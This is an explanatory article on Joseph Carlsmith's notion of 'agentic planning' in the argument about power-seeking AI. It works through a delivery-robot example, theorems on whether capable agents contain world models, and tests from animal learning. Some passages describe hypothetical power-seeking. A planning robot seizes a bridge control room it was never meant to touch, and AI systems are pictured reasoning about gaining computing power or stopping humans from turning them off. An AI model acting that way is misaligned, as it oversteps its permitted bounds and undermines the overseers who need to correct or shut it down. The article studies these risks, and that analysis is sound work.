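# Which AI Systems Count as Agentic Planners

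## What agentic planning means and why the term was introduced

An agentic planner is a system that uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A person who decides to visit another city, buys a ticket, checks when the flight leaves and gets up early to pack is doing agentic planning. Some computer programs also fit this description, and part of the debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) depends on which ones do.

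The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith introduced the term in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He wanted to state a familiar worry as an argument that people could check premise by premise. The argument is roughly that (1) people will become able to build AI systems of a certain type; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive; (4) some of the systems in use will seek power in ways nobody intended; (5) this will permanently disempower humanity; and (6) that would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

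Every premise after the first depends on what "a certain type" means. Carlsmith defines the type by three properties: advanced capabilities, strategic awareness and agentic planning. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. It has strategic awareness if, in short, it understands what power would do for it. Agentic planning is the property that connects a system's objectives to its behaviour.

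### The two parts of the definition

Carlsmith describes agentic planning as selecting actions with the help of a model of the world, which represents how a system's possible actions cause outcomes. The system selects the actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria, which may be quite complicated.

His paradigm case is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it, or who works out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cuts it down. The traveller has a rough picture of what would follow from flying or driving, and compares the two on some mixture of cost, time and comfort. The traveller needs the picture to tell where each choice leads and the criteria to prefer one over the other.

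Carlsmith counts a system as an agentic planner only if it generates plans in order to choose outputs that promote its own objectives. A language model that continues the prompt "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan" may well write a good plan without doing this. Not all human behaviour counts as agentic planning either. Pulling a hand off a hot stove, for example, looks like a reflex. Carlsmith adds that the line between reflex and planning blurs quickly, because all complex thinking consists of many simple steps. Finding reflexes or rules of thumb inside a system therefore does not settle whether the system as a whole is doing something like planning a trip.

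He regards agentic planning as close to plain "agency" but chose the longer term because people are less likely to apply it loosely. They say that a microwave is trying to warm the food, or that a thermostat is trying to keep the house at 20 degrees, but they are less tempted to say that either one is planning to.

### A delivery robot

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from a small invented example. A robot delivers parcels across a river by one of two routes. Route A goes over a bridge and takes 10 minutes, or 40 if the bridge is shut and the robot has to turn back. Route B avoids the bridge and always takes 15 minutes. Each morning the robot receives a forecast of the chance that the bridge will be shut.

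The robot's *policy* is the rule or network that maps what it observes, here the forecast, to what it does. Its *world model* is whatever in the robot represents how its possible actions lead to outcomes, here the two routes, their times and the effect of a closure. Its *objective* is the set of criteria it uses to rank predicted outcomes when it chooses, which we'll suppose is average delivery time. *Search* means generating and comparing possible courses of action before acting, a small task here because there are only two routes.

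If p is the chance of closure, route A takes on average

(1 − p) × 10 + p × 40 = 10 + 30p minutes.

If the bridge has a 10% chance of being closed, the expected trip over it takes 13 minutes. This is less than route B's 15, so the robot takes the bridge. At a 30% chance, the expected trip takes 19 minutes, so the robot takes B. The two routes are equal when 10 + 30p = 15, where p is the chance of closure, so the robot switches to B when p rises above one in six.

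Suppose a second robot stores only the instruction "take A". On a morning with a 10% forecast, both robots take A, and an observer could not tell them apart. At 30%, the planning robot switches, but the second robot still takes A and loses an average of four minutes a trip. If the bridge closed permanently, the second robot would keep driving up to the barrier.

The stored instruction might have come from a programmer or from training. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical score, called *reward*, for what it does, and the training procedure adjusts the policy so that the score tends to rise. If the robot loses a point for every minute on the road and trains during a season when the bridge rarely closes, "take A" is a good policy for it to learn. Reward is different from an objective, though. Rewarding speed shaped this robot's policy, but the trained robot has no outcomes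 to rank, whether by speed or by anything else.

A planner's world model and objective can also vary separately. Suppose the planning robot keeps its map and forecast but ranks routes by how often the parcel arrives within 20 minutes. At a 10% chance of closure, route A, over the bridge, now succeeds nine times in ten and route B always does, so the robot takes B on a morning when it would previously have taken A. If the robot instead keeps its original objective but receives a wrong forecast, it may take the slower route while still choosing by average time. Carlsmith points out that people make this distinction all the time when they explain one another's behavior, separating what someone wanted from what the person believed or was able to do.

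Much of this predates Carlsmith's report. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment which he attributes to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses "consequentialist" for reasoning that selects a policy because of its forecast results, not for the moral theory of the same name. A chess program that searches far ahead is consequentialist in this sense, though only within the game. The entry's counterpart to the robot with the stored instruction is a program that has learned to play Pong. It may have no model of what moving the paddle would do, and may just be repeating policies that won before. Arbital calls such systems pseudoconsequentialist. Their behaviour fits a result because that result shaped it in the past, and the fit lasts only while the environment stays much the same. Another forerunner is Richard Ngo's 2020 analysis of the risk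 from AI, which Carlsmith considered the closest to his own.

### The "close enough" standard

For Carlsmith's purposes, a system has to be *close enough*, at some level of abstraction, to modelling and selecting outcomes that one can predict its behaviour as one would predict a planner's. Humans meet this standard at least some of the time, even if it turns out that the brain contains nothing that deserves to be called a world model and that people only describe themselves as "selecting the best-rated outcome" afterwards. Nobody may know yet whether humans literally do what the definition describes, and Carlsmith does not try to settle the question.

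Carlsmith applies the same standard to machines and places no constraint on the algorithm or the form of representation. The delivery robot would count even if engineers opened it up and found only learned numbers, with no identifiable map or list of routes, provided that it changed routes in response to the right forecasts, adapted sensibly to a new bridge and new travel times, and generally did what a planner with that objective would do. Under this standard, Carlsmith describes such systems as *actually* using models to choose plans. By hypothesis, any remaining difference between doing so and behaving just as if they did would not affect predictions of their behavior.

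It is harder to establish that a real system is close enough. Under this standard, being an agentic planner is also a matter of degree, since planners differ in how flexible and sophisticated their models and plans are.

### What the definition is for

Carlsmith needed the concept to identify the systems to which his argument about power applies. By power he means roughly anything that is useful to many different agents in a given environment, whatever their goals, such as money, computing resources, influence over people, or continuing to exist and operate. A system pursuing nearly any goal might therefore have a reason to acquire power.

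The delivery robots show why it does not apply to everything. Suppose the planning robot could take over the control room that decides when the bridge shuts, with no downside. It could then hold the bridge open and take route A in 10 minutes every time. At a 10% chance of closure, this saves three minutes on average compared with taking route A without control of the bridge. At 30%, it saves five minutes compared with route B. If the robot's model covers the control room and its search reaches this option, it takes over the control room, even though doing so is not part of its objective. The robot that stores "take A" does not, although control of the bridge would help its deliveries just as much, because it does not choose options by how useful they are.

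The objective also matters. If a robot ranks routes only by how often it arrives within 20 minutes, route B already succeeds every time, so controlling the bridge would gain it nothing. Carlsmith allows for such cases, because his hypothesis of instrumental convergence is an empirical claim about what to expect by default from capable planners whose objectives have gone wrong. As an exception, he imagines an electrical-grid controller that plans, against its designers' intentions, to supply only one of two towns, yet never considers any plan that involves gaining power. He doubts that such a system would be easy to produce by training, since it would have to keep passing over plans that serve its objective while having a world model good enough to recognise them.

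Carlsmith cites an OpenAI experiment as evidence that machines can learn the value of resources. OpenAI trained two teams of programs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, so neither team earned anything for handling objects. The hiders still learned to lock blocks in place as barricades, the seekers learned to use a ramp to get past them, and the hiders then learned to seize the ramp before the seekers could reach it. Carlsmith acknowledges that it is unclear how much agentic planning these programs did. Training could have produced the ramp-grabbing as a stored habit, much as it could produce "take A". The experiment is therefore better evidence that resources help in pursuing goals that do not include acquiring them than evidence about planners.

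Carlsmith also asks whether the argument needs planning at all, and sketches a version without it. If a system reliably brings about a certain outcome across a wide range of complex circumstances, and there is reason to think this behaviour will carry over to a new circumstance in which gaining power would promote that outcome, then one should expect the system to gain power. This version depends mostly on the assumption that the behaviour will carry over. Carlsmith finds the argument strongest when people expect, openly or tacitly, that something like agentic planning will develop.

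Carlsmith tried to define his terms so that the relevant predictions would hold. A strategically aware planner, as he defines it, is already the sort of system one would expect to notice and use the advantages of power. The risk is that someone might call a system a planner in a weaker sense, because it produces sensible multi-step behaviour, and then predict that it will seek power, which follows only if it is a planner in the more demanding sense. He considers this one of the most likely ways for the whole argument to mislead.

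### A broad definition, narrowed by strategic awareness

Because the standard is predictive, Carlsmith leaves out many properties that people associate with the word "agent". An agentic planner need not have an explicitly represented objective function, and it need not be helpful to think of it as maximising expected utility. It need not plan in all circumstances, and observers need not be able to tell easily whether it is planning. Its objectives need not be simple, long-term, constant across circumstances or reducible to a set of intrinsic values. It may consist of many interacting parts, none of which is an agentic planner. It need not be able to modify itself or keep learning while in use. It needs no particular opportunities for action, so a system that only answers questions can qualify, and its plans may concern only how to distribute its own internal resources. Its planning may also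 be episodic, starting when someone gives it a task and stopping when the task is done.

In his summary for the Alignment Newsletter (2021), Rohin Shah called the definition "very broad" and warned that it lacks many of the connotations readers might expect from the word "agent". He noted that human thinking counts as agentic planning, although it is probably not just a planning algorithm.

The term is broad enough to include the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which Carlsmith lists as an agentic planner, though nobody expects it to seize control of anything. His argument excludes AlphaGo because it lacks strategic awareness. A planner has strategic awareness if the models it uses in planning represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. As a loose test, those models should let it answer questions such as what would happen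 if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, about as well as a human could. AlphaGo's models represent only the game of Go, so however deeply it searches, it can't find a way to get more computing power or disable its off switch.

To meet the condition, a system has to *use* those models in generating its plans, not just have the knowledge. A language model might accurately describe what would happen if an AI system resisted shutdown, but Carlsmith would not call it strategically aware if that knowledge played no part in choosing its actions.

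This idea also has a forerunner in Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, which describes the point at which a system understands that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, that it is surrounded by programmers with their own beliefs and goals, and that the complicated outside world can be relevant to its goals. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, the need to think about off switches may begin when a system combines this awareness with consequentialist reasoning across domains. Arbital's example of such reasoning is a chain that leads from making a chess move to winning a tournament, collecting prize money, renting a car, and buying milk at the supermarket. Carlsmith similarly pairs planning with strategic awareness, but the planning he describes may stay within a single narrow domain, so all of the breadth comes from the awareness.

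In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith distinguished between being capable of agentic planning and having one's behaviour driven by it, which the original definition had left partly implicit. A language model might be able to plan but still produce a given answer without basing it on a prediction of its consequences, as people often do. He also argued that a planner will seek power only if further conditions hold. It must stick to its plan long enough to execute it, and its search must include options that involve gaining power. It must also care about outcomes far enough ahead for the power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, may not have time to break into extra computers. Finally, seeking power must look better, all things considered, than the best alternative. In his view, existing AI agents already have the planning capability and the planning-driven behaviour,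 at least in weak forms. He finds it harder to judge whether they consider options for gaining power or look far enough ahead.

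## Using a model of the world

Carlsmith's definition first requires a world model. A prediction that leaves out the system's own possible actions is not a world model. The delivery robot's forecast gives the chance that the bridge will be shut, which is the same whatever the robot does. The robot can choose a route only because it also has a map and travel times, from which it can work out what would happen if it did or didn't drive to the bridge. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl a related distinction between knowing that a symptom tends to go with a disease and knowing whether taking an aspirin would cure a headache. A planner needs the second kind of knowledge, about what its own actions would do.

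In reinforcement learning, researchers usually write such a model as a set of probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), where s is the current state, a is an action and s′ is a state that might follow. For example, if the robot drives onto the bridge approach, it might have a 0.7 probability of getting across and a 0.3 probability of having to turn back.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the other things people call world models. A program that continues a clip of a street scene without accounting for anything it might do there has no world model in Carlsmith's sense, however realistic the video looks.

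### Where the model comes from

Designers can supply the model by giving a robot a map and a table of travel times, for example, or by writing the rules of chess into a chess program. They can read and correct such a model, but the robot can't plan a route over a new bridge until someone adds it to the map.

A system can also learn its model as a separate part. In a common design that Oh describes, an encoder compresses each observation into a short code. A second component combines this code with the latest action and its memory of earlier steps, and a third component uses the result to predict the next code. A decoder turns codes back into observations, which helps in training. The system can simulate a whole course of action without carrying it out by feeding each prediction back in as the next starting point. The game-playing program MuZero plans with a learned model, though its design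 differs in detail. Because the model is separate from the objective, the system can keep what it has learned about the world when its task changes.

The remaining possibility is that the model is implicit in a network's weights. If engineers train a network only to turn observations into good actions, training may still produce something that makes predictions, even though nobody built a part for that purpose. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model, because a machine that keeps sensing and reacting can use the world itself as its model. However, researchers have found signs of implicit models inside several game-playing networks.

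### Having a model, having an accurate one, and using it

Having a model of the world, having an accurate one, and using it to choose actions are three different things. A robot that plans with a ten-year-old map is using a model, although some of its plans will fail. Another robot might keep a perfect map in memory to show to technicians but drive by the stored instruction "take A", so the map has no effect on where it goes.

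Carlsmith's definition of planning requires the system to have a model of the world and use it. The model's accuracy affects how well the plans work, but he requires accuracy only when he adds strategic awareness. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view of agents that choose by comparing what they expect to observe with what they would prefer. Such an agent can't act without some beliefs about the world, but they need not be correct.

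Whether a system has a model of the world, whether that model is accurate, and whether the system uses it are questions that call for different evidence. Researchers can check accuracy by comparing the model's predictions with events, and use by changing the model and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes with it. If a technician erases a bridge from a robot's map and the robot still drives to the bridge, the robot was not relying on the map. Checking whether a system has a model is easy when its designers built one, but hard when the model may be somewhere in the weights. For this reason, people have looked for a proof that any system that performs well enough must contain a model.

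### The good regulator theorem

The best-known argument that control requires a model comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that designing a regulator requires making a model of the system it regulates. Engineers had thought of making a model as one option among many.

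Conant and Ashby's theorem concerns a system, a regulator that responds to the system's state, and an output that depends on both. A good regulator makes the output as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy, which is zero when the output is always the same and rises as it becomes more varied. Suppose that in some state the regulator switches at random between two actions that lead to different outputs. It could lower the entropy by always taking the action whose output is already more common overall. If both actions lead to the same output, switching between them has no effect on entropy, but Conant and Ashby exclude it as unnecessary by requiring the simplest of the best regulators. Such a regulator therefore takes one fixed action in each state of the system.

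Conant and Ashby call this correspondence between states and actions a model, which is a weak sense of the word because several states may share one action. Suppose the delivery robot can detect whether the bridge is open, and the output is its travel time. If it takes the bridge when it is open and route B otherwise, its trips last 10 minutes on some days and 15 on others. If it always takes B, every trip lasts 15 minutes and the entropy of the output is zero. The best regulator therefore ignores the bridge, yet it counts as a model of the bridge under the theorem, even if it stores nothing except "take B".

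Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the "model" in the good regulator theorem may assign the same action to every state, and that a fixed response is poor evidence that an agent can predict anything. John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the theorem's original paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen in mathematics. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem doesn't cover good regulators that are more complicated than necessary.

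Researchers have proposed two kinds of repair. Wentworth adds an information bottleneck, a limit on how much information can pass through the regulator, and gives conditions under which the best minimal regulator must build an internal model. Virgo and colleagues instead redefine what it means to have a model. They count an agent as a good regulator if, from at least some starting conditions, it and its environment stay within a desired range forever, as when a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses things. This theorem applies very widely, but the beliefs depend partly on how the observer describes the agent, and they may be trivial. An observer would interpret the robot that always takes B as having a single belief, that the bridge is either open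 or shut, and never revising it.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues set a more demanding standard of competence than a regulator's single task, requiring an agent to be able to pursue many different goals in the same world. They prove that anyone who can see how such an agent responds to goals can work out the world's transition probabilities from those responses, without looking inside the agent.

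The assumed environment is simple. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, and they stay the same over time. The agent sees the full state.

The agent is a deterministic policy that takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The simplest goals are to bring about some state or action now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence that the agent must complete in order, and the number of simple goals in the sequence is its *depth*. Sequences joined with "or" make a composite goal. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault.

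Competence has two parameters, the maximum goal depth n and the failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy. If δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as that policy would. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent was built or trained, or whether it is rational in the economist's sense.

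Now suppose that an experimenter wants to know the chance p that the delivery robot will have to turn back at the bridge. The true value is 0.3, and each attempt is independent. She gives the robot a composite goal with two options:

- turn left first, then attempt the bridge ten times and have to turn back at most k times; or
- turn right first, then attempt the bridge ten times and have to turn back more than k times.

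The robot's first turn serves only to show which option it has chosen. The experimenter asks for its first move with k set to 0, then 1, then 2, and so on. When k is 2, the left-hand option has a 38% chance of success and the right-hand one 62%, so a perfect agent turns right. When k is 3, the chances are 65% and 35%, so it turns left. The experimenter divides 3, the value of k at which the robot switches, by the ten attempts and gets 0.3. She needs only the robot's first moves, so it never has to go near the bridge.

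This works because the switch happens at the median number of failed crossings, which is always within one of the average, 10p. An imperfect agent gives a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.5, the agent may choose an option with only half the other's chance of success, so it might switch at two, three or four, and the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. The experimenter recovers the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

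Writing p̂ for the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

Each attempt at the bridge adds two steps to the goal, the attempt and its result, and the opening turn adds one, so 100 attempts make a goal of depth n = 201. With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.42 / 180), or about 0.048, so the estimate must lie between roughly 0.25 and 0.35. Four times as many attempts would halve the bound. If δ were 0.9, so that the agent might succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, the bound at the same depth would be 0.145, and reducing it to 0.048 would take nine times as many attempts. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

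The bound is weak for rare events. If the robot had to turn back only once in a thousand attempts, the same calculation with δ = 0.1 would allow an error of 0.0033, more than three times the true probability. The agent could therefore meet the bound without having learned that the bridge ever closes.

Richens and colleagues also tried the procedure in a small random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience and queried them with goals of different depths. At a goal depth of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But these agents had explicit models and planned with them, so the experiment is evidence that the procedure can recover a model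 from the behaviour of an agent that has one. It does not test whether an agent trained without a model acquires one.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The result does not hold for agents that care only about the next step, which Richens and colleagues call *myopic*. They prove that even a perfect myopic agent's choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. To choose well, the agent only has to know which action is most likely to produce the desired state immediately, not how likely that is. For example, if every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, so the agent's choices would be compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

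Short-sighted agents can still have models. The delivery robot plans only a single trip, yet it has a good map. The theorem shows only that success at immediate goals does not prove that a model exists, so to tell whether such agents have one, researchers must examine their internals or find other evidence.

### From a recoverable model to a used one

For agents with longer goals, the theorem shows that the policy contains a model and partly determines how accurate that model is. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established any specific use of the model, such as planning. The change in the paper's title is consistent with this limit. An earlier version, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), was titled *General agents need world models*, and the later version replaces "need" with "contain".

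If engineers ran a robot planner on every possible goal and history and recorded its answers in a table, they could build a second robot that looks up its moves there. The two robots would have the same policy, so an experimenter would recover the same probabilities from both, but only the planner would predict anything when it acts.

How much this matters depends on what else the two robots will face. Under Carlsmith's "close enough" standard, they are equivalent as long as the table covers every case. They stop being equivalent if the bridge's closure rate changes, because the second robot, like the one that stores "take A", can't take in the new figure. The theorem can't be used to distinguish them here because it assumes that the probabilities stay fixed. Richens and Everitt showed in an earlier paper (2024) that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal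 model of its environment.

The table is also impossible to build in practice. Ten attempts at the bridge can produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sequences of outcomes, and any selection of these can be joined with "or" to make a goal. The number of such goals has 309 digits. A real network is far too small to store a separate answer for each, so if it can handle most of them, it must compute its answers from something more compact. The transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. This is the same idea as Wentworth's bottleneck. It makes it likely that a very versatile agent uses a model, but doesn't prove it. An agent with a narrow range of tasks may still manage with stored habits.

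### Extensions and replies

Later work has relaxed some of the theorem's assumptions and questioned others. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds that the agent can't fully see. An agent that randomises must still learn about its environment, although its choices give a less precise estimate of that environment and δ has to be below one half. Cifuentes also shows that the agent only needs to handle goals with two alternatives, which requires much less versatility.

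Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the idea of an agent that is about equally competent at everything. They prove that if an imperfect agent chooses based only on the current state and the goal, then for any failure rate below 1, it will fail more often than that on some goal, perhaps a very deep one. Asking about longer goals is therefore not enough to keep improving the estimate for a single agent of this kind. They propose checking one transition at a time. A web agent's success may depend on a few steps, such as logging in or submitting an order form, while it may have a completely wrong picture of parts of the site that it doesn't need.

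For each transition that passes their check, Lu and colleagues bound the error in the agent's implied estimate of its probability. With p = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and goals about as long as before, the bound is about 0.03, compared with 0.048 from the original theorem. Most of the 0.03 comes from the agent's failure rate, and longer goals do not remove that part. Their main procedure takes the true probability as an input and checks the agent's choices against it. This suits an evaluator who already knows how the login page behaves and wants to test whether the agent does, but it is less helpful for learning how an unfamiliar world works.

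A further assumption is that someone can give the agent a goal and observe what it does. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes the explicit label that tells an agent which task or environment it is in. The agent then has only its own experience to go on, so any knowledge of the world has to be in its memory. This is closer to the situation of a robot starting work in an unfamiliar city. Researchers can also look for the model in the agent's memory, though finding it there would again leave open whether the agent's choices depend on it.

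### How rich a model must be

The definition doesn't specify how much of the world a model has to cover. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* explains that models in general need to capture only the properties that matter for their purpose. A Go board, a road and a society can all be "worlds" in this sense, but they require very different models.

The rules of Go determine which position follows each move, so a short program can model the board perfectly. The opponent's replies are the only uncertainty. On a road, a planner has to predict other drivers and pedestrians from incomplete observations, but it can usually plan just a few seconds ahead and ignore most of what it sees. In a society, the relevant outcomes may take months to arrive and depend on people who have their own beliefs and react to the planner, so no one can write down the transition probabilities.

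Longer plans also need better models, because errors accumulate. If each one-step prediction is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, 100 predictions in a row will all be right only 37% of the time. A model that is accurate enough for planning a lane change could be useless for a plan of that length.

A model's richness depends on what it includes as well as how precise it is, and for Carlsmith's argument about power, what it includes may matter more. Human models of society are rough, and his test for strategic awareness doesn't require more precision than that. But if the delivery robot's map leaves out the control room, the robot can't plan to take it over, however precisely it estimates the bridge's closure rate.

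## Choosing actions for their predicted outcomes

Carlsmith's definition also requires a system to select its actions because of the outcomes its model predicts. A robot with a map, for example, would have to choose its road based on where the map shows it leads. Many things reliably bring about a result without selecting actions this way. Carlsmith lists thermostats, bottle caps, forest fires, balls rolling down hills, and robots twitching at random as things that are not agentic planners.

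The twitching robot acts, but it doesn't choose its movements for their results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it would sit in the same place if the bottle were empty. A ball reaches the bottom of a hill because gravity pulls it down the slope under it at each moment, and it would roll the same way if there were a pit in its path.

Forest fires are harder to dismiss. Carlsmith notes that the researcher Katja Grace often uses them as an example of something that meets many proposed definitions of agency, because a fire tends to bring about a certain kind of outcome fairly robustly. If firefighters clear a strip of ground, embers may blow across it and start the fire again on the other side. But the wind can also blow embers into lakes, and the fuel beyond the strip has no influence on where they land.

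A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting and switches the heater on or off. The setting is a little like an objective, but the thermostat is not a planner, because it has no model of what the heater does and does not compare predicted outcomes. It will switch the heater on in a cold room even if the sun is about to warm it. Engineers also build controllers that do plan, on a small scale. These controllers predict the room's temperature under several heating schedules and run the cheapest one that keeps people comfortable.

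### Optimising without planning

Some definitions do include the rolling ball. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimizing system* as a physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting points, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. A ball in a valley qualifies because it ends up at the bottom wherever in the valley it starts, even if something knocks it sideways as it rolls. A tree qualifies too, because it keeps growing towards its full size after it loses a branch.

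Billiard balls bouncing around a table do not qualify, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. The bottle cap does not qualify either, because it keeps the water in place but does nothing to return a drop that someone takes out.

Flint considers a system as a whole rather than looking for a part that does the optimising. For example, a person trying to make money would fail without a liver, but Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is optimising for money. This approach works for trees and valleys. It also means that the definition specifies where a system ends up but not how it gets there.

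A planner can accept a step that makes things worse now because its model predicts a better result later. In Flint's example, a robot has the goal of getting a ball to the bottom of a valley. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, a ball rolling on its own stops there, but a sufficiently intelligent robot can lift it over. This briefly moves the ball upwards, away from its destination. Gravity can't do this, because only the slope at the ball's present position affects which way it rolls.

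The robot is also easier to redirect than a ball rolling by itself. A tiny change to its memory could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest, and it would get past barriers just as well. No change that small would send the rolling ball to a different place. Flint calls this property *retargetability* and suggests it may point towards something like the concept of an agent. One would expect retargetability in a system that can keep its model of the world while its objective changes.

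A system can also plan without optimising in Flint's sense. For example, a robot that plans carefully with a map so old that most of its roads no longer exist may never get near its destination.

### Two tests from animal learning

Psychologists who study animals have long had to distinguish actions chosen for their results from habits. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press it because it expects food, or because pressing has become automatic. The rat behaves the same way in either case as long as nothing changes, so experimenters change the conditions to tell the two apart.

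In *outcome devaluation*, experimenters make the food less attractive, for instance by letting the rat eat as much of it as it wants, and then give the rat access to the lever again. A rat that was pressing to get the food now presses less, while one that was pressing out of habit carries on. The experimenters withhold the food during this test because otherwise the rat could learn from pressing that the lever now brings something it doesn't want, and even a habit would fade.

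In *contingency degradation*, the food keeps its value, but experimenters deliver it just as often when the rat does nothing as when it presses the lever. A rat whose behaviour depends on what pressing achieves will press less once it learns this, while a rat with a strong habit will keep pressing.

Both tests can be applied to the delivery robots. Suppose that the forecast gives a 10% chance of closure, so both the planning robot and the robot that stores "take A" would normally use the bridge. Today, however, the customer won't open the door until 15 minutes after the robot sets off. The roads are the same as ever, but arriving in 10 minutes is now worth no more than arriving in 15. By the bridge, the customer gets the parcel after an average of

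0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 40 = 17.5 minutes,

compared with 15 minutes by route B. Once someone tells the planning robot about the door, it switches to B on its next trip. The other robot goes to the bridge.

As an example of contingency degradation, suppose the depot starts sending every parcel by drone, which takes ten minutes whatever the robot does. Driving over the bridge no longer affects the delivery. If the planning robot's objective gives even a little weight to saving its battery, it stays at the depot. The robot that stores "take A" still drives over the bridge, but without a parcel.

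In both tests, an experimenter has to look for a change in behaviour before new rewards have had time to produce a new habit, because with enough retraining the robot with the stored instruction would also learn to stay at the depot.

The results can mislead in either direction. If nobody tells the planning robot about the locked door, it will take the bridge and seem to act out of habit, even though it is planning with out-of-date information. A robot that never compares routes can also seem to plan if a programmer has stored the rule "if the door is locked, take B". One success is therefore weak evidence of planning, but the evidence gets stronger as the robot copes with more kinds of change that nobody prepared it for.

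### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar idea to define agency in general. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would not have been any bigger if the pipe had been wider.

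Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

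and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3.

Now suppose the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left. A mouse that chooses in order to get the cheese should start choosing left. It should also start choosing left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips the opposite way. If the experimenter makes both changes, right becomes the better choice again. A mouse that goes right out of habit would choose correctly only when both changes are made, and only by luck.

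The experimenter has to change the rule that connects the mouse's choices to their results, and then see whether the mouse's rule for choosing changes too. The mouse must have a chance to learn about each change, for example over repeated trials. Pushing it to the left once, after it has chosen, would reveal nothing about why it chose to go right.

The same method can distinguish a system's goal from the means it uses to reach it. The mouse responds to changes in the ice only because the mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenter makes the mouse equally likely to get the cheese wherever it stands, the ice no longer affects its choice. The mouse still responds to changes in where the cheese is likely to be, even if getting it has no further effects. Kenton and colleagues use this difference to identify the cheese as the goal. They prove that, under suitable assumptions,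 their procedure correctly identifies who is choosing what, and for what purpose.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a machine that cools the room, it would still switch the machine on whenever the room was cold. But if its designers had known about the new machine, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same about most policies produced by reinforcement learning. The policy does not adapt after training ends, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

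This can reveal influence that designers meant to rule out. Some researchers proposed that a content recommender should try to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers often build such models from records of past clicks. If the content affected people's opinions differently, those records would differ, and so would the predicted clicks and the recommendations. The system as a whole therefore adapts to how it influences people.

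Carlsmith's criterion applies to the system itself, so a thermostat doesn't count as a planner just because a thoughtful engineer designed it. A system can also meet the criterion while failing to adapt to some changes. Suppose nobody can alter the planning robot's stored map. If roadworks slow the bridge route, the robot will keep using the old travel time. It still compares the two routes every morning using the forecast, and Carlsmith doesn't require a planner to keep learning while in use. Its failure shows only that it can't find out about roadworks. To test whether a system plans, an experimenter has to change something the system can detect.

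### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The tests so far give a yes or no for each change. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) instead proposes a numerical measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

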